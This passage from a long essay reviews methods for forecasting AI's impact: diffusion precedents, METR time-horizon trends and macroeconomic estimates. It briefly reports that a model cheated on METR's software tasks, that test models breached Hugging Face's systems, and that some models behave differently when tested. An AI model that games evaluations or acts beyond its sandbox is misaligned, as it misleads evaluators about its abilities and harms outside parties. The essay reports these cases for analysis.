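|---|---|---|---|
| Invention of methods | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around popular ideas |
| Innovation in products | An AI code editor | Studies of how much it helps professionals | Models can do a task but not reliably |
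| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Users need time to learn, and safety matters |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalization | Economic indicators | Organisations, laws and norms have to change |

A breakthrough in the first stage doesn't remove the delays in the later stages, so Narayanan and Kapoor say their forecast would hold even if AI research sped up enormously. They support the forecast with cases from each of those later stages.

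Self-driving cars show how long it can take to make a product. The program AlphaZero taught itself chess by playing against itself for a few hours. Self-driving cars also improve with practice, but their developers needed more than two decades because a car that is still learning can kill someone. Much of what an organisation knows is also unwritten, so developers may have to repeat this kind of learning in each industry, or even each firm.

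Safety concerns also delay adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor examined about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques. A more complex tool for predicting sepsis, made by the software company Epic, did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so its success in the tests came partly from cases doctors had already recognized.

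Adaptation can take the longest. Narayanan and Kapoor draw on the economist Paul David's study of how electrification took decades to raise productivity. At first, factory owners saw no large benefit from switching to electricity. The gains came when they redesigned whole factories around production lines, which also meant training workers differently and giving them more autonomy.

These cases are a good argument against expecting a laboratory result to change the economy within months, but weaker evidence that the delay will last decades. A capable AI might help a firm reorganise its work, whereas electricity could not help a factory owner redesign the factory. AI Frontiers similarly argues that AI could speed up its own adoption by automating regulatory paperwork. If so, forecasts based on these precedents overestimate the delay, though nobody knows by how much.

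### What the essay predicts about work and risk

Narayanan and Kapoor describe what they consider the median outcome and do not give probabilities. They expect more and more jobs to consist of telling AI systems what to do and checking that they do it. As machines make a task cheap, its economic value falls and people move to other tasks. On this view, AGI defined by "economically valuable" work keeps getting further away, because automation changes which work is valuable.

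Narayanan's slides discuss radiology. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. Official projections now show the occupation growing for decades. Hinton's mistake is a good warning against predicting what will happen to a job from the automation of one of its tasks. But radiology is only one job, and Narayanan also acknowledges that the internet "decimated" some professions.

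Two of the essay's predictions are specific enough to test. It predicts that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. It argues that fast computation helps in chess but cannot remove the randomness that limits forecasting. The essay concedes that "meaningfully" leaves room for argument, since people have known weaknesses such as poor calibration.

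The essay gives most weight to harms that people cause with AI, such as mass surveillance, growing inequality and the weakening of the free press. It calls catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI acts disastrously against its developers' intentions, a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could find out. It compares this risk to the asteroid YR4, which in early 2025 was estimated to have about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, until better measurements resolved the uncertainty.

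Narayanan and Kapoor doubt such a catastrophe mainly because organisations test a system on small tasks before they trust it with large ones. A robot that stole paperclips because someone told it to fetch them quickly would never get control of a factory. Such testing is good at catching a machine that takes orders too literally, but less good at catching one that behaves differently when tested. Narayanan and Kapoor treat that as an engineering problem. They point out that developers can inspect a system's internals and that other defences, such as better cybersecurity, would remain if testing failed.

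### How the authors have revised it

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor reduced their thesis to the claim that a new capability affects society through a chain of many steps, and that people can intervene at each one. They call this "a very weak claim" that many readers find almost tautological. But those steps could take four years or forty, so the claim doesn't support their forecast that the effects will take decades, which depends instead on the comparison with electricity and computers.

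The guide also holds that AI's benefits and risks arise when it is deployed, not when it is developed. But in 2026, OpenAI models that were still being tested breached Hugging Face's systems, so they did harm outside OpenAI before they were deployed.

By May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan were separating their arguments about work and risk more clearly. In their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, they replied to the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepted their view of the labour market but not their view of the dangers (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026). They agreed that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". Whether AI makes attacks more damaging depends on whether it helps attackers or defenders more, and the history of factories offers little evidence about that. They propose to counter misuse through resilience, meaning stronger defences throughout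 society.

Two months later, in *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) told a machine learning conference that the framework is correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems. Even then, Narayanan argued, no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. The discontinuity condition turns much of the forecast into a projection that the effects will be gradual if there is no discontinuity. A forecast would also require an estimate of how likely a discontinuity is.

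*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), the latest statement, announces a research organisation to study the bottlenecks and collect evidence on recursive self-improvement. It still holds that human and organisational change will set the pace more than AI capabilities will. Although few readers would expect it from the word "normal", the paper also calls for "dramatic institutional change".

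### Agreement with the AI 2027 authors

In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor joined the AI 2027 team, who seem to be their natural opponents, in publishing eleven points of agreement in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. AI 2027 is a scenario in which AI automates AI research and quickly becomes superintelligent. Many of the points depend on the idea of "strong AGI", which the two groups define roughly as AI that can do virtually everything the best people can do, but faster and more cheaply.

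Both groups hold that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI exists, with industries handing over tasks gradually as they come to trust it. They agree that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if someone built and deployed it within a decade. They expect AI to match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks soon, possibly by 2027 or 2028. Yet none of them would be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website at the end of 2029.

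In the statement, the groups also jointly forecast that in early 2029 strong AGI would probably not exist, most people would still have jobs, and AI would be unable to discover new science independently. The last prediction already looks doubtful after the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, although a mathematician worked with Claude on the proof. At the time of the statement, three of the AI 2027 authors gave 2030, 2033 and 2035 as their median dates for strong AGI.

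On policy, the groups agree that nobody has solved alignment, the problem of training AI to act as people intend, and that current systems should not control anything critical. They want developers to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors to check them, and governments to hire people who understand the technology. They think the spread of AI through the economy is generally good, but that a secret, rapid improvement in AI capabilities would be dangerous.

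Narayanan and Kapoor think developers can't build strong AGI in a laboratory, because the systems would have to learn from long use in the real world. AI 2027 predicts that progress will accelerate once AI can do AI research. Historical diffusion rates can't settle this disagreement about how to reach strong AGI, because they describe how technologies spread after their invention.

### Whether "normal" is a finding or a premise

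Critics object that Narayanan and Kapoor assume what they need to show. *AI is not normal technology*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, accuses them of inferring from gradual impacts that AI is continuous with past technologies, and from that continuity that AI is normal. A slow start does not justify those steps, because the first year could seem gradual even if AI were spreading much faster than earlier technologies. On the curves in the first table, adoption in 2027 would be 11% if AI spread like electricity and 15% if it spread four times as fast.

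The blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, reduces the dispute to one premise. If AI comes to do everything people can do, but better, no jobs will be left for people, and if it doesn't, some will remain. This is close to the truth, since *AI 2027* and its opponents agree that strong AGI would not be normal, but it leaves out when AI would reach that point. A government that expects the change in 2030 needs different policies from one that expects it in 2070.

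Narayanan and Kapoor partly accept the objection. They describe their position as a worldview, and say that two contradictory worldviews can each seem tautological to the people who hold them. They also call it as much a prescription as a prediction, because people can choose to keep AI under control. But a prescription can't be checked against events. According to a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, Narayanan would change his assessment significantly if a fairly general personal assistant worked "out of the box" in 2025 or 2026. That condition is more useful because anyone can check it by trying out an assistant.

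### Which history to compare AI with

Using general-purpose technologies as the reference class leads to a forecast of gradual change over decades, but AI may be an outlier in that class. Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn't magic. It's just weird* (2025) calls it "far more unknowable" than electricity or the internet. The Industrial Revolution, a larger comparison, also suggests slow gains at first but much greater change in the end, since it turned farming societies into urban ones. The IMF considers it possible that a fourth such revolution is under way.

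Other researchers compare AI with the few times when growth accelerated across the whole economy. In a 2000 paper, the economist Robin Hanson divided human history into eras of hunting, farming and industry, and estimated that output grew about a hundred times faster in each era than in the one before. If another era began and followed the pattern, the world economy would double in days or weeks instead of years. Hanson rightly called this only a weak suggestion, because the pattern is based on just two transitions.

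In 2020 David Roodman, then at Open Philanthropy, fitted a mathematical model to estimates of world output over about 12,000 years. In such models, a larger economy produces more ideas and so grows faster. Suppose that one doubling takes 40 years, the next 20, the next 10, and so on. These times add up to 80 years, at which point output becomes infinite. In Roodman's model, the median date for this was 2047. Output can't become infinite, and Roodman did not take the date literally, but he saw the result as a reason to doubt that growth must stay steady.

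The long-run record supports taking an acceleration in economic growth seriously, but not predicting when it would happen. Estimates of output thousands of years ago are very rough, and world growth has slowed since the 1960s, although the earlier pattern implied it would speed up. Still, a forecaster can't dismiss explosive growth as unprecedented without explaining why the last two centuries are a better sample than the last twelve thousand years.

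The choice of comparison depends largely on whether AI will replace people in the work of inventing and reorganising. People did that work when steam, electricity and computers arrived, which is one reason it took decades. If people still have to do it, general-purpose technologies are the better comparison. If AI can do it, the larger accelerations become more relevant, because in Roodman's kind of model a growing supply of ideas speeds up growth.

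### A dispute about history more than about machines

In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) call people who expect AGI to transform society "transformationalists" and their opponents "skeptics". They argue that the two groups disagree more about the history of technological change than about the technology itself. In their account, the groups differ over whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict, and what path technology follows over the long term.

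The sceptics' best evidence is that people made the same arguments for accelerating progress long before modern AI. In 1904 the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal extraction to a general "Law of Acceleration". He later predicted that by 2025 at the latest, technological progress would look like "a straight line to infinity". The inventor Ray Kurzweil makes a similar argument using S-curves. He accepts that each technology levels off, but holds that a new one then takes over with a steeper curve, so progress as a whole stays exponential. A sceptic and a follower of Kurzweil can therefore agree on every data point for one technology and still disagree about whether progress as a whole will level off.

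Fisher and Severini are right that much of the dispute is not technical. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but still expect slow effects because electricity's effects came slowly. But whether a laboratory can build strong AGI without years of real-world feedback is a technical question. Experiments could settle part of it, and so could evidence on whether intelligence needs biology, which Fisher and Severini count among the non-technical questions.

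### One forecaster's record over thirty years

In 1995, Spyros Makridakis, known for competitions that compare statistical forecasting methods, used the Industrial Revolution as a guide to forecast what computers and telecommunications would do by 2015. In 2017 he reviewed the results and made a similar forecast for AI. *The Forthcoming AGI Revolution* (2025), which he wrote with a co-author and the chatbot Grok, looks back on both forecasts.

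The 1995 forecast correctly predicted telework, online shopping and global connectivity, but missed the rapid growth of the internet, smartphones and social media. Makridakis and his co-author say it underestimated the pace of change because it relied on linear projections. The 2017 forecast was that AI would automate mental work and disrupt employment, but large language models arrived sooner than predicted, and the forecast gave too little weight to public resistance and rivalry between states.

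Makridakis therefore did well at predicting the kinds of change but worse at predicting their speed, which he twice underestimated. By contrast, most of the 1967 forecasters' errors were predictions of things that never came. But the evidence from Makridakis is thin, because he graded his own predictions without listing or counting them, and some of his grading is careless. For instance, his review counts Amazon's personalised shopping as something he failed to foresee in his 2017 paper, though Amazon had been recommending products since the 1990s.

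The 2025 paper offers four scenarios for AGI. It gives a combined 70% to the two favourable ones, in which AGI enhances human abilities or develops under international regulation, 20% to AGI escaping human control, and 10% to development stalling. The first three imply a 90% chance of AGI, but the paper gives no date or resolution criteria, so nobody could score these probabilities. It also doesn't show how it derived them from the history it reviews.

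### What adoption looked like by 2026

In August 2024, within two years of the first mass-market product, 40% of American adults used generative AI. Personal computers had reached 20% after three years. But Narayanan and Kapoor point out that this AI use took up 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours, and that a chatbot costs far less to try than a computer did in the 1980s. Measured by hours of use, AI may have spread more slowly than the PC.

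ChatGPT's early growth also slowed quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor note in their guide that its user count only doubled in the year after reaching 100 million, and that access is a poor measure of use. Almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users tried them on any given day. Then GPT-5 began choosing the right model automatically, and use of thinking models rose dramatically. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the 1% figure as evidence of slow diffusion, but the later rise shows that a product change can sometimes remove a barrier almost at once.

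Firms' adoption of AI was still low in 2026. In May, AI Frontiers reported Census Bureau data showing that in most sectors fewer than 10% of firms had implemented AI, and judged that sceptics about its economic impact were "winning on points". In November the historian Lee Vinsel went further, telling a conference that people were adopting generative AI "in the most normal way imaginable" (*GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, in his newsletter How to Think About Technology, 2026).

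These figures refute the prediction that firms would hand over most of their work as soon as models became capable. They should hardly change anyone's odds between the normal-technology view and AI 2027, because both predict gradual adoption until strong AGI arrives.

A forecaster can't measure the speed of diffusion from one year's adoption rate either. That requires several years of data collected with the same questions, preferably on both hours of use and the share of users. If 10% of firms make serious use of AI in 2026, the historical curves imply 12% in 2028 if AI spreads as fast as electrification did, and 15% if it spreads as fast as computing did. A figure above 20% would suggest that AI is spreading about twice as fast as computers did.

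## Extrapolating measured trends in AI

A forecaster who doubts that AI resembles electricity can measure AI itself. She picks a quantity, such as the computing power that goes into the largest models or the length of the tasks AI can complete, fits a line to its past values and extends the line.

Many of these quantities grow by a roughly constant factor each year, not by a constant amount. If H<sub>0</sub> is the value today and d is the doubling time, the value after time t is

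H(t) = H<sub>0</sub> × 2<sup>t/d</sup>

Taking logarithms turns this curve into a straight line, log<sub>2</sub> H(t) = log<sub>2</sub> H<sub>0</sub> + t/d, with a slope of 1/d. Forecasters plot such data on a logarithmic scale, where each step up the axis multiplies the quantity by the same factor. A standard regression finds the line closest to the data, and the doubling time d is one divided by that line's slope. Growing from H<sub>0</sub> to a target H takes d × log<sub>2</sub>(H/H<sub>0</sub>).

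At the end of 2025, the best model tested by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, could do about half of the software tasks that take a skilled person five hours. Doing as well on tasks of 167 hours, about a month of full-time work, would require the task length to grow 33-fold, or just over five doublings. If it doubles every 4 months, that will take about 20 months, until mid-2027. If it doubles every 7 months, that will take 35 months, until late 2028. The same data support both doubling times. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 196 days for a trend line that starts in 2019, 131 days for one that starts in 2023 and 89 days for one that starts in 2024. The choice of starting year alone can change the forecast by more than a year.

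Exponential growth looks small at first when measured in ordinary units. If AI can initially complete one-minute tasks and that length doubles every four months, it reaches 8 minutes after a year, about an hour after two years, 8.5 hours after three and 68 hours after four. The growth rate stays constant, but the first year adds seven minutes and the fourth adds about 60 hours.

### How METR measures a time horizon

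METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure behind these figures. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people need, that the model completes half the time. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do most of the tasks, and uses the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. It runs the model six times on each task and fits a logistic curve to the results, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. One way to write the curve is

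p(T) = 1 / (1 + (T/H)<sup>b</sup>)

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes people time T, H is the time horizon, and b sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. If H is five hours and b is 1, the model succeeds on a third of ten-hour tasks and 80% of 75-minute tasks.

The time horizon measures task length by how long people take, though it is often misread as the time an AI can work unattended. AI agents usually finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people do. METR's professionals also had no background in the particular project, so an experienced employee might need less than two hours for a "two-hour task". The 50% success rate is an average across tasks of similar length, not the chance of success on each one. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always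 succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR fitted several curves to data on models released up to March 2025, and an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. METR rejected an S-curve because growth had shown no sign of slowing, so the curve's ceiling would have been a guess, as it is when an S-curve is fitted to early adoption figures.

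### Where the tasks run out

In 2026, models improved so quickly that METR's tasks could barely measure them.

| Model | Date of estimate | 50% time horizon | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | January | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | May | at least 16 hours | Beyond the reliable range |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June | 11.3 hours or over 270 hours | Depends on how METR scores cheating |
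| Claude Mythos 5 | June | No estimate | Tasks too easy to give an upper limit |

METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Of its 228 tasks, 31 take people eight hours or more, but METR had measured human times for only five of those and estimated the rest. Only five tasks take 16 hours or longer, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*. The range for Opus 4.6 covers more than three and a half doublings. At four months per doubling, that is about 15 months of progress, so a forecaster who extends the trend from this model starts with more than a year of uncertainty.

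METR (2026) found that its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol changed greatly depending on how it scored runs in which the model cheated. According to eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026), the estimate was 11.3 hours if those runs counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. Cheating also occurred in other models. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that reviewers judged at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate.

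METR (2026) used 38 of its hardest software tasks to test Mythos 5 and could not establish an upper limit for the model. It still thought Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. On an open-ended research task, the model had chosen poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information.

The doubling time is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. If every task takes people twice as long as METR believes, every horizon doubles and the doubling time stays the same. An error that affects only long tasks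 would change the doubling time. ErnestScribbler suspects such an error, because METR may have given its harder tasks to more skilled people, but did not have the data to check.

Forecasters can easily misjudge the slope of a trend, as Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, found. In January 2026 she predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40. She had started from the long-run trend, which implied somewhat less than 20 hours, and raised it a little in case progress had sped up. A four-month doubling time would have given nearly 50. By March, after the result for Opus 4.6, she had raised her guess to over 100 hours and doubted that METR could create tasks fast enough to check it (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

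Cotra also doubts that the measure makes sense for much longer tasks. Several people can't usefully share the work of fixing one small bug, but a team can divide a year-long software project into pieces that each take a few weeks. If the division were perfect, AI that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could also do projects of any size. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, since someone still has to understand how the pieces fit together. But to the extent that it does, going from month-long to year-long tasks will be easier than the trend line implies.

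METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models are weaker on tasks that require judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful.

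### Saturated and contaminated benchmarks

METR's difficulty with long tasks is an example of *saturation*, which happens when models do so well on a benchmark that its scores no longer distinguish between them. If one model scores 97% and its successor 99%, the second may be slightly better or vastly better, and some of the remaining questions may be faulty. A straight line extended through the scores soon passes 100%, which is impossible. A curve that levels off at 100% fits better, but it levels off because the test has a maximum score, even if models keep improving. As Sarma and colleagues note, leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. A ten-year forecast based on benchmarks therefore has to join several of them together, and each join requires a judgement about how hard the new test is compared with the old one.

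*Contamination* produces the opposite error, a score that overstates a model's ability. If a benchmark's questions and answers get into the training data, the model can recall answers it could not have worked out. Sarma and colleagues report documented cases in widely used benchmarks, and recommend private test sets and questions that change every month. METR keeps many of its tasks private, which reduces contamination but not saturation.

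Even a clean, unsaturated benchmark has no natural unit. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that benchmark scores can rank models but can't show how much better one is than another. Each degree on a thermometer is the same amount of warming, but a rise from 0% to 5% on a test of making scientific breakthroughs might matter far more than a rise from 50% to 90%. Measuring tasks by how long they take humans provides a fixed unit, but Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that multiplying task length by the same factor doesn't always add the same difficulty for AI. Difficulty hardly rises between tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

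This might explain part of the faster growth since 2024, when the best models were crossing the easy stretch, but it can't explain all of it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of an hour and was already past that stretch. Nine months later Opus 4.5 reached 5.3 hours, a doubling time of less than four months.

### Whether the doubling time will hold

An extrapolation assumes that whatever caused past growth will continue at the same rate. The forum essay *METR Time Horizons* gives a reason to expect a slowdown. Horizons were growing about tenfold a year in early 2026, compared with threefold before 2024. The essay links the difference to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and developers reward success. Developers could expand this training very quickly while it used little of their computing power. Once it uses a large share, it can grow only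 about as fast as their total computing power.

There is also reason to expect progress to speed up. In November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's central estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. It also reports that AI probably accounted for most of the increase. Outsiders can't check this properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

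If better AI keeps speeding up AI research, the doubling time will keep shrinking, as it does in the timeline model behind AI 2027. Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. Five doublings then take about 16 months instead of 20. The difference grows with every further doubling, but it is hard to tell from a few years of data whether the doubling time is shrinking or constant.

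### The parameter that ruined Biological Anchors

Cotra had earlier dealt with an uncertain growth rate in Biological Anchors, a long report she wrote in 2020 while at Open Philanthropy. It forecast when AI would transform the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, by estimating how much computation it would take to train such a system and when a developer could afford that much.

Nobody had data on the first question, so Cotra took reference points from biology. One was the computation a human brain performs while a person grows up, which is about 10<sup>24</sup> operations (10<sup>15</sup> per second for a billion seconds). The highest was the computation in all the nervous systems of our evolutionary ancestors, about 10<sup>41</sup> operations. Other reference points between these used the size of the human genome or the computation needed to train a neural network comparable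 to the brain. Cotra gave each reference point a weight, which produced a probability distribution instead of a single number.

She answered the second question by extrapolating the price of computing, developers' willingness to spend, and algorithmic progress (the fall in the computation needed for a given result as methods improve). The median date was around 2050.

Cotra badly underestimated the pace of algorithmic progress. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI had found that the computation required to reach a fixed accuracy in recognising images halved every 16 months. Cotra assumed that computation requirements would halve every two to three years. Researchers at Epoch AI later estimated that they halved about every eight months for language models.

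A simplified version of the model shows how much the rate of algorithmic progress matters. Suppose that a system needs 10<sup>10</sup> times the computation of the largest training run in 2020, and that the computing power of the largest run doubles every year. If better algorithms halve the requirement every two and a half years, developers reach it in 2044. If they halve it every eight months, developers reach it in 2033. All other assumptions, including the uncertain biological ones, are the same in both cases.

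The blogger Scott Alexander, a co-author of AI 2027, reviewed the report in 2026. He found most of its other assumptions more or less right, and concluded that misjudging one parameter can ruin a whole model. Some of his readers suspected instead that if Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress had been higher, she might have adjusted something else to keep the answer respectable, because a date in the 2030s would have sounded absurd in 2020. Alexander thought this unlikely because only one study of algorithmic progress existed at the time, and even rounding its figure in the other direction would have given a date much too late. But Cotra could also have adjusted other parts of the model, and she changed several of them in 2022, when she moved her median to about 2040.

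Neither explanation is a reason to avoid models with uncertain parameters, because a guess made without a model leaves the same uncertainty unstated. A forecaster can recalculate the date with each parameter at the top and bottom of its plausible range, and publish the range of dates if one parameter moves the date by a decade. This works only if the parameter ranges are wide enough, which is hard to judge from a single study of image recognition.

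Cotra's more recent extrapolation is far more dramatic. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), she writes that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration at Anthropic compounds. This projection also depends heavily on one uncertain number, which is how strongly improvements in AI speed up AI research.

### From test tasks to real work

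METR's original tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, unlike most jobs. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of running automatic tests. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds that the recent acceleration is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, and warns that it may not extend to other work.

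In November 2026, OpenAI published data on its own researchers' use of AI. Agents finished 46% of the delegated research tasks that would take people two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such data with an extension of METR's chart, which implies that by September the best models could do 26.7-hour tasks with 80% reliability. According to Naam, this is 133 times the figure for real work inside OpenAI, which would be about 12 minutes.

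The factor of 133 probably exaggerates the gap, because Naam had to convert scores on a general index of AI capability into time horizons far beyond the range that METR considers reliable. The gap also depends on the 80% standard. If agents reach 80% success only on tasks as short as 12 minutes, yet complete nearly half of those lasting two to four hours, length explains only part of their failures. Some tasks may have been impossible or badly described, and a person might have failed at them too.

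Other evidence still supports Naam's main point. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met Epoch's standard for employees, including the two named in the title, which had the highest scores on Epoch's capability index. Naam also argues that real-work horizons are growing more slowly than the chart implies. That would be a more serious problem for forecasters, who can correct for a constant gap but not a widening one. So far the evidence for this is a few months of data from OpenAI. METR found similar exponential growth in several fields outside software, though at very different levels.

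### The premise a trend can't supply

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* observes that people often share METR's chart to suggest that AI will soon replace much of the world's office staff. The chart does not measure employment. Even a perfect forecast of what AI can do would not predict which firms will buy it, what the law will allow or how institutions will respond. In the summer of 2026, The Decoder reported that the US government was blocking Mythos 5, which no extrapolation from earlier time horizons could have predicted.

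Drawing a conclusion about society from a capability trend therefore requires at least one more premise. For example, someone might claim that half of today's programming jobs will disappear by 2030 because AI will be able to do month-long software tasks by 2028. A forecaster who is certain that AI will be able to do those tasks by then might give a 60% chance that the ability will carry over from tests to ordinary company software. If it does, she might give a 50% chance that firms will reorganise quickly enough to use it, and if they do, a 40% chance that demand for software won't grow enough to save the jobs. Multiplying these three estimates, none of which comes from the trend, gives the claim a 12% probability by this route.

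Once a forecaster states her premises, other people can dispute each one separately. A software manager may know how long a reorganisation takes, and an economist may know how much more software customers bought when it last became cheaper. A planner can also use the trend without predicting jobs from it. Sarma and colleagues suggest treating certain capabilities, such as completing software projects of several weeks without help, as signals to reconsider plans that assume slow progress. They would base changes in workforce policy on observed effects on jobs and productivity.

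## Economic models of what AI does to growth and work

Economists use equations to connect AI's abilities to jobs and growth. They make assumptions about how much of the economy's work AI can do, how widely firms use it and how much it saves them, then calculate the effects on output, wages and employment. These projections hold only if the assumptions do. AI Frontiers reports that, since ChatGPT's release, published estimates of how much AI will add to annual growth over the next decade have ranged from 0.1% to 30%.

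### A low estimate from two numbers

The best-known low estimate comes from Acemoglu (2024), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT and a Nobel laureate, asks how much AI will raise total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per combined unit of labour and capital. The answer takes one multiplication:

TFP gain ≈ share of GDP from the tasks AI affects × average cost saving on those tasks

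This is a version of Hulten's theorem, a standard result in economics. If bookkeeping makes up 5% of the economy's costs and AI makes it 10% cheaper, the economy can produce the same output for 0.5% less.

For the first number, Acemoglu used a study in which GPT-4 rated about 19,000 work tasks by the share of each task that AI could do. Tasks rated above 50% account for 20% of US work, measured by wages. A second study, on computer vision, estimated that firms could profitably automate 23% of exposed tasks within ten years. Multiplying 20% by 23% gives 4.6%.

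The estimate of the cost saving comes from two experiments. Professionals with access to ChatGPT finished short writing tasks 40% faster, and customer service staff with an AI assistant resolved problems 14% faster. The average, 27%, is a saving on labour, which makes up 53.5% of costs in the affected industries, so the total saving is 0.27 × 0.535, or 14.4%.

The TFP gain is then 0.046 × 0.144 = 0.0066, or 0.66% over ten years, which is less than 0.07 percentage points a year. If firms also invest more as productivity rises, GDP grows by about 1.16% over the decade.

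AI Frontiers gives the TFP gain as 0.71%, probably from an earlier draft, since the published article gives 0.66%. It also calls this gain 25 times smaller than the 18% growth in a scenario by the economist Anton Korinek. But the 18% is for one year and the 0.71% is for ten, so Korinek's yearly figure is more than a hundred times larger.

The first four rows of the table are Acemoglu's own calculations. The last two come from putting larger numbers into the same formula, which becomes less accurate as the changes grow.

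| Assumption | Share of GDP affected | Cost saving | TFP gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 4.6% | 14.4% | 0.66% |
| Include an experiment in which programmers worked 56% faster | 4.6% | 19.3% | 0.89% |
| Firms can profitably automate 30% of exposed tasks | 6% | 14.4% | about 0.9% |
| AI saves much less on tasks that are hard to learn | 4.6% | 14.4% (easy), 3.7% (hard) | 0.53% |
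| Firms can profitably automate every exposed task | 20% | 14.4% | 2.9% |
| AI halves the cost of half of all work | 50% | 50% | 25% |

The estimate looks stable in the first four rows because the inputs barely change, and all of them describe the AI of about 2023. The programmers in the experiment used a tool built on GPT-3. Nobody had measured what share of tasks language models could profitably do, so Acemoglu used the figure for computer vision and admitted that this was "not an innocuous step". He also set aside the possibility that AI will transform science, because large advances of this kind seemed unlikely within ten years.

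Acemoglu also had reasons to think 0.66% was too high. Firms may need many years to reorganise around AI, and experiments tend to use tasks that suit it. Some of the measured gain may not benefit anyone. Many students would pay to have everyone quit social media, and in a rough calculation based on this, manipulative uses of AI add 2% to GDP while making people 0.72% worse off.

The estimate is a reasonable guide to what early chatbots would do for the economy if they improved only a little. Planners can't use it to forecast the effects of AGI, because AGI by definition does most economically valuable work, and the baseline limits AI to 4.6% of that work.

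### Why replacing researchers could speed up growth

A cheaper way to do existing work makes an economy richer once. For growth to stay higher, something has to keep improving, and in most growth models that is the stock of ideas. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use a common form of the "idea production function":

new ideas per year = q × R<sup>λ</sup> × Q<sup>φ</sup>

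Here Q is the stock of ideas, R is the resources used for research, and q is a constant. If λ is 1, doubling those resources doubles the flow of new ideas. A negative φ means each discovery makes the next one harder. Jones and Tonetti set λ to 1 and φ to −2, following earlier research on how much more effort discoveries now take. With these values, dividing both sides of the equation by Q gives the growth rate of ideas, q × R / Q<sup>3</sup>. Once the stock of ideas has doubled, keeping the same growth rate takes eight times the research resources.

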